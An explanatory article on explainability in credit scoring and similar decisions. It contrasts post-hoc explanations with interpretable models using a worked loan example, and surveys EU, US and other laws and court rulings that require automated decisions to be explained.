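# Explainability laws, post-hoc explanations and intrinsically interpretable models

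## What makes a model a black box, and what are the two ways to explain its decisions?

Lenders, employers and public agencies use statistical models to sort applicants. Explainability laws entitle people to reasons when such a model contributes to a decision against them. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) cites two of these laws, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending. Reasons are hard to give when nobody can follow the model, and researchers have responded in two ways. Some keep the model as it is and use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour made after training. Others build an intrinsically interpretable model, whose structure a person can read as the reason for its predictions. Researchers still disagree about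 whether a post-hoc explanation is good enough for a refused loan or a medical diagnosis.

### From inputs to a decision

A predictive model is a function that takes facts about a case, called inputs, and returns a number, called the score. During training, a program adjusts the function until its scores match the recorded outcomes of past cases as closely as possible. To turn the score into a decision, a lender also has to pick a threshold, the score at which a refusal becomes an approval.

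Suppose a lender's model has only two yes-or-no inputs: whether the applicant has a steady income and whether their debt is low. The lender approves applicants who score 60 points or more.

| Steady income | Low debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 20 | refuse |
| yes | no | 40 | refuse |
| no | yes | 30 | refuse |
| yes | yes | 90 | approve |

The whole table fits in one line of algebra. Let I be 1 for a steady income and 0 otherwise, and let D be 1 for low debt and 0 otherwise. Then

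score = 20 + 20 × I + 10 × D + 40 × I × D.

The last term is an interaction that adds 40 points when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Without it, the highest possible score would be 50, and the lender would refuse every applicant.

An applicant with a steady income and high debt scores 40, so the lender rejects the application. The applicant wants to know why. How hard that is to answer depends a good deal on the kind of function that produced the score.

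### Four kinds of model

A linear model gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results. Credit scores often work roughly this way. The German credit bureau SCHUFA now publishes a score that runs from 100 to 999 and adds up points for twelve criteria. One criterion is how many times a person applied for or opened a current account or credit card in the past year. SCHUFA awards 117 points for none, 82 for one, 44 for two and zero for three or more. Anyone can check the sum by hand. The older SCHUFA score used about 250 data points, according to the law firm PwC Legal.

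But a linear model cannot reproduce the loan table, because it can give low debt only one weight. In the table, low debt adds 10 points for an applicant without a steady income and 50 points for an applicant with one.

A decision tree, which is a flow chart of questions with a score at each end point, or leaf, can reproduce it. The loan tree starts with income, then moves to debt, and its four leaves hold the scores 20, 30, 40 and 90. The refused applicant reaches a leaf after two questions.

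Gradient-boosted trees are a sum of many trees, often hundreds, each built to correct the errors of those before it. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, describe a well-known version; of the 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published on its blog in 2015, 17 used it. Every tree sends the applicant to one of its leaves, every leaf holds a number, and the score is the total over all K trees:

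score(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x).

Training adds one tree at a time. At each step, the program looks for the tree that most reduces the remaining error, after subtracting a penalty for trees with many leaves or large numbers on their leaves.

The loan table is small enough to show this by hand. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of the four kinds of applicant, the trees are fitted to the table's scores with no penalty, and the first two trees are limited to one question each. The first tree splits on income and gives 25 points without a steady income and 65 with one, which are the averages of the two groups. The second splits on debt and corrects part of the remaining error by subtracting 15 points for high debt and adding 15 for low debt. Every applicant's score is now off by 10 points. A third tree, with two questions, adds 10 when both conditions hold or neither does,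 and subtracts 10 otherwise.

The refused applicant's score of 40 is now 65 − 15 − 10. Each number is easy to look up, but a lender couldn't offer the minus 10 as a reason, because it corrects two earlier approximations and makes sense only alongside them. In a model with several hundred trees and dozens of inputs, one applicant's score is the sum of many such corrections.

A neural network passes the inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by learned weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The loan model needs only three units. One passes on I, one passes on D, and one computes I + D − 1 with negatives set to zero, which gives 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The network then multiplies the three results by 20, 10 and 40 and adds 20 to their sum, which reproduces the table. A patient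 reader can follow a network this small. In a real network, according to Molnar's *Methods Overview* (2025), from a textbook on interpretable machine learning, a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, and no human can trace the path from the inputs to the result.

Size and interactions between inputs are most of what makes a model hard to read, so the family a model belongs to does not settle whether people can read it. Molnar treats a regression with hundreds of inputs as only partly readable, since a person can look up any one weight without grasping the whole. Boosted trees are quite readable if the programmer limits each tree to a single split, because their sum can then be grouped into one contribution per input, which makes it an additive model.

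### Complexity and secrecy

A black box is a model whose predictions people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that these two causes should be kept separate. Her standard example, in Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. Defendants cannot see its formula because it is a trade secret. Experts designed COMPAS by hand from surveys, and its documentation suggests to Rudin that people could understand the model if the company published it. The example is not purely one of secrecy, though, because COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors and Rudin elsewhere calls it overly complicated.

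The reverse case is a large neural network whose developer has published every weight, but whose reasons for its decisions are still unclear. Rudin points out that publication still helps outsiders, because they know which inputs the model uses and what form it has, and they can test it. With a secret model, they may be unable to submit even one test case.

Secrecy also encourages complexity, which in turn helps protect the secret. Four test applications are enough to copy the loan model in full. Rudin observes that any very simple secret model runs this risk, which gives its owner a motive to make it more complicated. Zhong and colleagues want to remove that motive. They start from a readable model that a company keeps to itself, and they give each refused applicant a true but deliberately narrow reason. If the model refuses anyone with an income below 5,000, a 20-year-old applicant might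 read "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under". The statement is correct for everyone it describes and reveals less of the rule, but it might leave the applicant believing that age counted.

A model can be opaque because the reader lacks the technical knowledge to understand it. The sociologist Jenna Burrell listed technical illiteracy as a source of opacity in 2016, along with complexity and secrecy, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) restates her list. Complaints about SCHUFA's new score suggest how much this can matter. SCHUFA publishes the score as a sum that anyone can add up and presents it as completely transparent, but *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), collects complaints from people who could not work out why their rating had dropped. One man with more than 300,000 euros at hand and no debts could not accept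 his 695 points. The federation chose striking cases, so they don't show how common such confusion is, and some of the complaints concern SCHUFA's vague replies to questions rather than the points themselves.

The way a model was trained can also be opaque. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) borrows a distinction between training opacity, where experts cannot explain how the data led to the model's particular weights, and inference opacity, where they cannot explain why a particular input led to a particular output. Training can be opaque because small changes in the data, even in their order, can change the resulting model. The refused applicant wants to know why a steady income and high debt led to a 40, which is a question about inference.

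### Two ways to explain the refusal

Suppose the lender hides the loan model and lets an outsider only submit applications and read the scores. The outsider resubmits the refused application with low debt instead of high debt, and the score rises to 90. Removing the steady income instead lowers it to 20. The outsider can now tell the applicant that the lender refused the loan because of the high debt and would have approved it with low debt. This is a post-hoc explanation, and the outsider produced it without learning whether the model is a tree, a formula or a network. Methods that work this way are model-agnostic, while model-specific methods need access to the model's internals. Saliency maps, for example, use a neural network's internals to mark the parts of an image that most influenced its output.

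In the intrinsically interpretable approach, the lender uses a model that people can read and takes the explanation directly from it. The applicant gets the path through the tree: steady income, high debt, 40 points, below 60. The explanation is the calculation itself, so nobody has to estimate it. People disagree about what exactly makes a model "interpretable", and the two approaches are not always clearly separate. Molnar gives the example of logistic regression, a standard readable model whose weights most people can't understand without some arithmetic after training.

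With two yes/no inputs, the approaches hardly differ, because the outsider can try all four combinations and recover the table. With thirty, there are 2³⁰ possible applicants, more than a billion. Trying them all is impractical, and no one could take in the full table. The outsider has to summarize the answers from a sample, so the explanation is an approximation that may be wrong about some applicants.

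Both explanations so far have been local, meaning each concerns one decision. A global explanation describes the whole model. For the readable loan model, it is the table itself, or the rule that the lender approves only applicants who have both a steady income and low debt. A global post-hoc explanation of the locked model might instead report that, across the four kinds of applicant, a steady income raises the score by 40 points on average and low debt raises it by 30. These averages are correct, but no applicant gains exactly 30 points from low debt. Some gain 10 and others gain 50, and the averages don't show this interaction, which every approval depends on.

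A local explanation can be short and exact even when the global one is very long. Rudin describes a lender's model made of hundreds of conditions, any one of which is enough for a refusal. One might be a recent missed payment together with a high share of accounts in arrears. For a client who meets this condition, it alone fully explains the refusal. Someone checking the model for unfair treatment would have to read all of it. Applicants mostly want the local explanation, while regulators, or the lender's own staff when something has gone wrong, often need the global one.

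### What is in dispute

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes, because a separate explanation can never match the black box completely and will therefore sometimes mislead. Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation that doesn't fully match the model's reasoning can still help doctors predict the model's outputs, catch its mistakes and justify their own decisions.

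The case for a readable model also depends on how much accuracy it loses. Rudin holds that the loss is usually negligible on structured data with meaningful inputs, the kind lenders have, whereas *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a small advantage for the black box. If Rudin is right, a lender has little to lose by switching to a readable model, however useful post-hoc explanations may be.

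## Which laws require an automated decision to be explained?

In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since 1977, when a typical scoring system was a sheet of points. European lawmakers approached automated decisions through data protection law. They first restricted decisions made by machines alone, then added rights to information about those decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years over whether this information amounted to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the EU settled most of the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a refused phone contract. Newer laws raise further questions, such as what the right to explanation in the EU's AI Act can achieve before the end of 2027.

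### Reasons for refused credit

The US Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating against women. In 1976 it extended the Act to race and other grounds and required lenders to give reasons for any "adverse action", which includes refusing credit, revoking it or worsening its terms. A lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The Senate committee behind the amendment expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves. It also wanted applicants to learn where their finances fell short and to be able to correct a lender's mistakes.

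Lawyers call the resulting document an adverse action notice. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the notice to state the principal reasons for the decision. Under the regulation, it is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or that their score was too low. So a lender could not tell the refused applicant from the loan example only that they scored 40 and needed 60. It could probably give the reason as "excessive obligations in relation to income", a phrase from the regulation's sample form.

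Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for a decision based on a scoring system must be factors that the system actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason just because it would puzzle the applicant. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough, even if the applicant can't tell whether they had lived at their address for too short a time or too long. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but discourages giving more than four.

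It also describes how a lender might pick them. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. It can also use the average for all applicants, or another method. Both comparisons assume a scorecard that gives every factor its own points, as SCHUFA's new score does. The loan model doesn't do this, because 40 of its points depend on income and debt jointly. The reason for denial is still clear for the applicant with a steady income and high debt, since only debt separates them from the people the lender approves. It is less clear for an applicant who has neither a steady income nor low debt. The lender can list both factors, but with dozens of interacting inputs it would have to choose among them, and the commentary has no rule for dividing points that several inputs earn together.

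### France in 1978 and the European directive of 1995

Article 2 of France's data protection law of January 1978 prohibited courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile, and prohibited public bodies and companies from relying on such a profile alone. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and challenge the information and reasoning behind automated processing whose results were used against them.

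The European directive of 1995 extended both ideas to the rest of the EU in weaker form. Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or other significant effects if it was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of them, such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. Article 12 added a right to learn the "logic involved" in such decisions. Each member state had to write these rights into its own law, and they led to little case law.

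France has since gone further than the EU for decisions by public bodies. Under a law of 2016 and a decree of 2017, a person who receives an individual administrative decision based on an algorithm can ask how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, what operations it carried out, and which parameters it applied to their case, and any weights given to them. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, ruled that public bodies may not base such a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the responsible official's control and validation. The official must be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the processing worked in their case, which is a more demanding duty than most private lenders face.

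### What the GDPR provides

The General Data Protection Regulation replaced the 1995 directive in May 2018 and applies directly in every member state. Its rules on explanation are spread across several provisions.

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation that collects or receives personal data to tell people about any automated decision-making, its significance and likely consequences, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to the same information on request at any time, including after a decision.

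Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not mention an explanation, but Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" among the safeguards. The recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation, but they create no rights of their own.

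### Whether this was a right to explanation

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman opened the dispute in 2016 by writing that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. They argued that an adequate explanation would at least describe how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. A person should be able to find out, for instance, whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority.

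Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They separated global explanations of a system from local explanations of a particular decision, and argued that only Recital 71, which is not binding, provided for a local one. The European Parliament had wanted the article itself to require an explanation, but the final text mentioned it only in the preamble, which suggested to them that lawmakers had deliberately left it out of the article. They argued that Articles 13 and 14 did not require a local explanation either, because those articles apply when an organisation obtains the data, usually before there is a decision to explain. Since Article 15 repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, they read it as covering the same general information about the system.

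Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles defended the right later that year. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training, and that it must be good enough for that person to use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that explaining a system can be kept separate from explaining a decision. A model of this sort always returns the same score for the same inputs, so anyone with a full account of the system and the person's data can derive the decision. In the loan example, an applicant who knows that the lender requires both conditions can work out the reason for the refusal without help. The same is possible in principle for a model with several hundred boosted trees, but nobody could do it without a computer.

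The disagreement was therefore about whether the same words could require more under Article 15, once there was a decision to ask about. Textual argument could not settle this without a ruling.

### Credit scores as decisions

The EU's highest court first had to decide whether the credit bureau or the bank makes the decision when a loan is refused because of a credit score. A German bank had refused an applicant a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. When the applicant asked SCHUFA for details, it disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that only the bank made decisions.

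In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Without this ruling, the credit bureau would owe no explanation even though it knows how the score arises, and the bank would owe one but usually lack the information to give it. People can now request an explanation directly from the company that built the model. The ruling does not cover scores that a bank treats as a minor factor among others.

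### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Austrian case, C-203/22, had been on hold until that ruling. A mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a contract costing ten euros a month with a customer (CK in the judgment), because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The bureau challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. Until then it had essentially told her only her score and that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the bureau, and its decision became final. CK then asked the city of Vienna, which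 was responsible for enforcing the decision, to carry it out. The city refused, saying the bureau had done enough, although the bureau had told her nothing new since the decision.

CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna found that it could not enforce a duty to explain without knowing what the duty required. It appointed an expert, who listed the minimum an explanation should include: the personal data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the bureau to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

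The information that the bureau had given CK, including her score, showed that she had very good credit. Yet the phone operator had acted on an assessment that she could not be relied on to pay ten euros a month. The Vienna court took this as a clear sign that the bureau's account did not match the facts, and it asked the Court of Justice whether a right to information is worth anything if a company can answer with false information.

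### What the Court required

The Court of Justice of the EU began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents in other language versions of the GDPR differ in meaning. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish words for "important". The German and English words can refer either to how intelligible the information is or to its value. The Court decided that all these meanings apply together. It treated "logic" the same way. The Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the Court included both in its definition.

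The Court then asked what the information is for. Article 22 lets people state their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Citing Recital 71, the Court concluded in paragraph 57 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. Selbst and Powles had read the regulation correctly on this point. Wachter and her co-authors correctly argued that a recital creates no right by itself, but the Court found the right in a binding article and used the recital only to interpret it.

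Under paragraph 58, the organisation has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The word "actually" rules out a general description of how credit scoring works, as well as an accurate account of any calculation other than the one behind the refusal. The Court applied this to CK's two conflicting scores. If the Vienna court confirms that the operator received a different assessment, the bureau has to give her access to it and explain how it came about and why it differs from the good score it reported to her. This is close to a legal requirement for faithfulness, which researchers define as the degree to which an explanation describes what a model really computes.

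An explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easy to access. Under paragraph 59, a company therefore does not meet its duty merely by handing over a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step of the process in detail. The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum, and the formula, which the expert thought essential, is insufficient on its own. The judgment doesn't prohibit disclosing a formula alongside an explanation in plain words, and for a model as small as the loan example, its one-line formula might help.

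Under paragraph 61 of the judgment, an organisation must explain a decision however complex the process, so companies with large models are not exempt. The person must be able to understand which of their data the process used. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they should also understand how it used them. The English text of paragraph 61 does not include this addition, though paragraph 58 supports a similar reading.

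In paragraph 62 the Court gave its only concrete hint about the form an explanation could take. In a case like CK's, a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible if the company told the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For example, the company could tell the refused loan applicant, "with low debt you would have scored 90, and we would have approved the loan". Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not rule that such an explanation is always enough.

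The Court was more cautious about verification. CK can check whether the personal data behind the score are correct through her ordinary right of access to the data, not through the right to an explanation. The Court did not give her the year's worth of other customers' scores that the expert had proposed disclosing. If the full material has to stay confidential, a regulator or judge, rather than CK, will compare the bureau's explanation with the real calculation.

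### Trade secrets

The bureau's main defence was secrecy, which the Court addressed in paragraphs 74 to 76. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the allegedly protected information to the competent regulator or court. That body then weighs the interests and decides whether the person may see all of it or only part. Staff of data protection authorities are bound by professional secrecy, so disclosing the material to them does not make it public.

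As a rule, Austrian law denied people access whenever an answer would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow this, because EU law requires access and secrecy to be weighed case by case, and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. A company also can't use secrecy as a reason to refuse all information.

It is hard to predict how far secrecy will limit the explanations applicants receive. A few refused applicants could reconstruct a model as small as the loan example by comparing their letters, but a regulator might see no serious threat to the secret if the model is large. The judgment gives a procedure for such cases but no measure of how much disclosure is too much.

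The ruling also left CK's own dispute unresolved, because in a preliminary ruling the Court of Justice interprets EU law and the national court, here the one in Vienna, decides the case. The ruling came more than five years after a court first found that the bureau owed her an explanation.

### When a person makes the final decision

The ruling covers decisions under Article 22, which applies only to solely automated ones. If a loan officer considers the score before refusing a loan, the bank can argue that Article 22 does not apply. Under the SCHUFA judgment, Article 22 still applies in some of these cases, where the officer relies heavily on a credit bureau's score. Several newer EU laws drop the word "solely".

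The new Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, is the most important of these laws for borrowers. Member states have had to apply it since 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data, however much a person contributes. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also state their view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive covers most consumer loans up to 100,000 euros but not mortgages. As with any directive, borrowers rely on the national law that implements it.

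The EU's Platform Work Directive gives people who work through apps a similar right. A platform must explain any decision that an automated system made or supported, and it must give written reasons if it suspends a worker's account or refuses payment. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

### The AI Act after the July 2026 changes

The AI Act of 2024 contains two provisions on explanation, which serve different people. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to make the system transparent enough for deployers (the organisations using it) to interpret its output. A lender that buys a scoring model is a deployer, so Article 13 helps the lender but gives the loan applicant nothing directly.

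The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the applicant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The annex covers recruitment and creditworthiness assessment, as the law firm Cobalt notes, and eligibility for public benefits. Article 86 excludes the annex's critical infrastructure category. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. For loans, the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive will usually provide it, so Article 86 should add most in hiring, education and benefits, where a person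 often signs off on what a system recommends.

Both provisions were due to start on 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These sections, including Article 13 in Section 2, will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The omnibus did not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, or change its start date, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026.

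It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, Article 6(2), is in Section 1, which has been postponed. A lender or employer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can invoke Article 86 before then. A rejected candidate could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers would have delayed the right explicitly if they had wanted to. The first argument seems to be the stronger reading of the text, since the annex is only a list until Article 6 gives it legal effect, but the omnibus does not settle the question.

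Under Article 111(2), which the European Union reworded in the omnibus, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as warning that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside it indefinitely. Caroli was speaking in April about the draft, but the final text keeps the exemption. The exemption appears to cover Article 86 as well as the technical requirements, because Article 111(2) refers to the whole regulation and deployers count as operators under the Act.

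### Pending changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a second omnibus, which would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. The article would list the conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that a contract can justify an automated decision even if a human could have made it. The EU's data protection regulators replied that the changes need clarification to be meaningful and legally sound, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

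The member states' governments seem to have been unconvinced by the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text in the Council had apparently dropped these changes. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. Talks between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament also has a position. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament on the GDPR and the related rules for electronic communications. The current Article 22 remains in force until the institutions agree.

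A less prominent part of the proposal could matter more to people seeking an explanation. The right that CK used is part of the general right of access in Article 15, and the Commission wants to let organisations refuse access requests that they consider abusive. The regulators accept that the law should be clearer about abuse, but SCL reports that they object to treating a request as abusive merely because it serves a purpose other than data protection. A worker who wants evidence for a pay dispute has such a purpose, and Uber drivers have used access requests in this way. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

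### The United States since 2022

American law had the firmest duty to give reasons, but Congress wrote it without boosted trees in mind. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, tried to fill the gap with guidance. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders still owe specific reasons when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify any, and that they may not use a model that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender has to be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which might be impossible with less interpretable models.

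A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with the sample form. Some lenders were ticking the nearest reason on the list, whatever their model had used. The CFPB said this was unlawful if the listed reason did not accurately describe the real one. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped or what they bought would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

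On 12 May 2025 the agency withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. The circulars interpreted the law for the agencies that enforce it, so withdrawing them did not change the Act or Regulation B. The Act still requires specific reasons and has no exception for complicated models. The commentary on Regulation B still requires the reasons to be the factors that the lender actually scored, and separately warns against ticking the closest item on the form. But lenders and borrowers can no longer point to an official statement of how these rules apply to machine learning. The older texts have no equivalent of the CFPB's specific warning about post-hoc approximations, although a lender whose approximation was wrong would still have given inaccurate reasons.

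States are adding duties that go beyond credit. California's rules on automated decision-making take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Min's *The ADM moment*, businesses that use the technology for significant decisions must give notice beforehand, offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human, and explain the outcome. Decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care count as significant. The rules cover only technology that replaces human decision-making or comes close to it, so they exclude tools that merely advise a manager. They also exclude many bank loans, because California's privacy law exempts data that a federal financial privacy statute already covers.

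Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have required organisations that made an unfavourable decision about matters such as a loan, a job or a home to state the principal reasons, how much an AI system had contributed, and the type and source of the data. The legislature postponed the law and then replaced it in 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which applies from January 2027.

### Britain, Australia and other countries

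The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened it. Since February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have allowed solely automated decisions in general and restricted them mainly where they use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. Organisations must tell people about significant decisions of this kind and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The new articles refer to "information" about the decision and do not use the word "explanation". British law still contains the right to meaningful information about the logic involved, but British courts may consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings without having to follow them, because both came after Brexit.

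Australia's new duty, which Min also describes, is lighter. From 10 December 2026, organisations under its Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies how a program uses personal information if the program makes, or plays a substantial part in, decisions that significantly affect people. These policies are written for the public at large, so a refused applicant could learn that a lender uses a program, but not why the program turned them down.

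The individual right to an explanation is becoming common elsewhere. Since 2021, China has let people demand an explanation of automated decisions that have a major effect on their interests, and South Korea introduced a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions in March 2024. Quebec's law, in force since September 2023, is among the more specific. On request, a company must disclose the personal information it used and the reasons, principal factors and parameters that led to a fully automated decision. Min argues that privacy laws like these will matter more than AI statutes, because they apply whenever an organisation processes someone's data, whereas AI statutes mainly control which systems enter the market. The uncertain start of Article 86 gives that argument some support, at least for now. The EU's data protection authorities have also chosen automated decisions in recruitment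 as the subject of their 2027 joint enforcement action.

The main duties already in force in early December 2026 are these:

| Law | Trigger | What must be explained | To whom | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refusal, revocation or worsening of credit, with or without a model | Specific principal reasons | Applicant | 1977 |
| French rules on public decisions | Individual administrative decision based on an algorithm | The algorithm's role, the data, and the parameters applied to the case | Person concerned, on request | 2017 |
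| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Obtaining personal data for solely automated decisions with significant effects | Logic involved, significance and likely consequences | Person whose data it is | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decision with significant effects, including a score on which others draw strongly | Procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | Person concerned, on request | May 2018 |
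| Quebec's private-sector privacy law | Decision based exclusively on automated processing | Data used, reasons, principal factors and parameters | Person concerned, on request | September 2023 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Person concerned | February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on the output of a high-risk system, with significant adverse effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Person concerned, on request | 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 |
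| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | The assessment, including the logic, risks and effects of the processing | Consumer, on request | 20 November 2026 |

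## How far has legislation driven the research?

Researchers were writing programs that gave reasons decades before the GDPR or the AI Act. Papers on explainable AI (XAI) nevertheless often open with the law, and *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) says that XAI evolved in response to expectations and to regulations such as the AI Act. That is hard to defend as history, but legislation could have driven the research without starting it, by raising interest and leading to more papers, shaping particular methods, or bringing in money and customers. The evidence is strongest for an effect on methods, though only on a few of them. Legislation probably raised interest too, by an unknown amount. The best-known funding programme was military, and consumer credit is the only industry where the law clearly created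 demand.

### Explanations that no law required

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, could show the rules behind its advice. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) quotes the rule that if an organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. A doctor who doubted the advice could check both conditions. No statute required MYCIN to show its rules. Its designers included the feature because they expected doctors to ignore a program that could not explain its advice.

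The technique worked because people had written the rules, so it was little help with models that learn from data. Even in its own time, it left the harder questions to humans. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends a tax cut because inflation is high but doesn't explain how anyone decided that inflation was high.

The abbreviation XAI dates from 2004, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Michael van Lent and his colleagues used it for a US Army training game in which simulated soldiers could explain what they had done.

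Methods for explaining trained neural networks also came before the GDPR. Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman posted their work on saliency maps for image classifiers in 2013. LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model around it, went online in February 2016, two months before the European Parliament adopted the GDPR. Both methods came after the 1995 directive, which already mentioned the "logic involved" in automated decisions, and after the Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012. But "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, presented the method as a way to help users judge whether to rely on a prediction.

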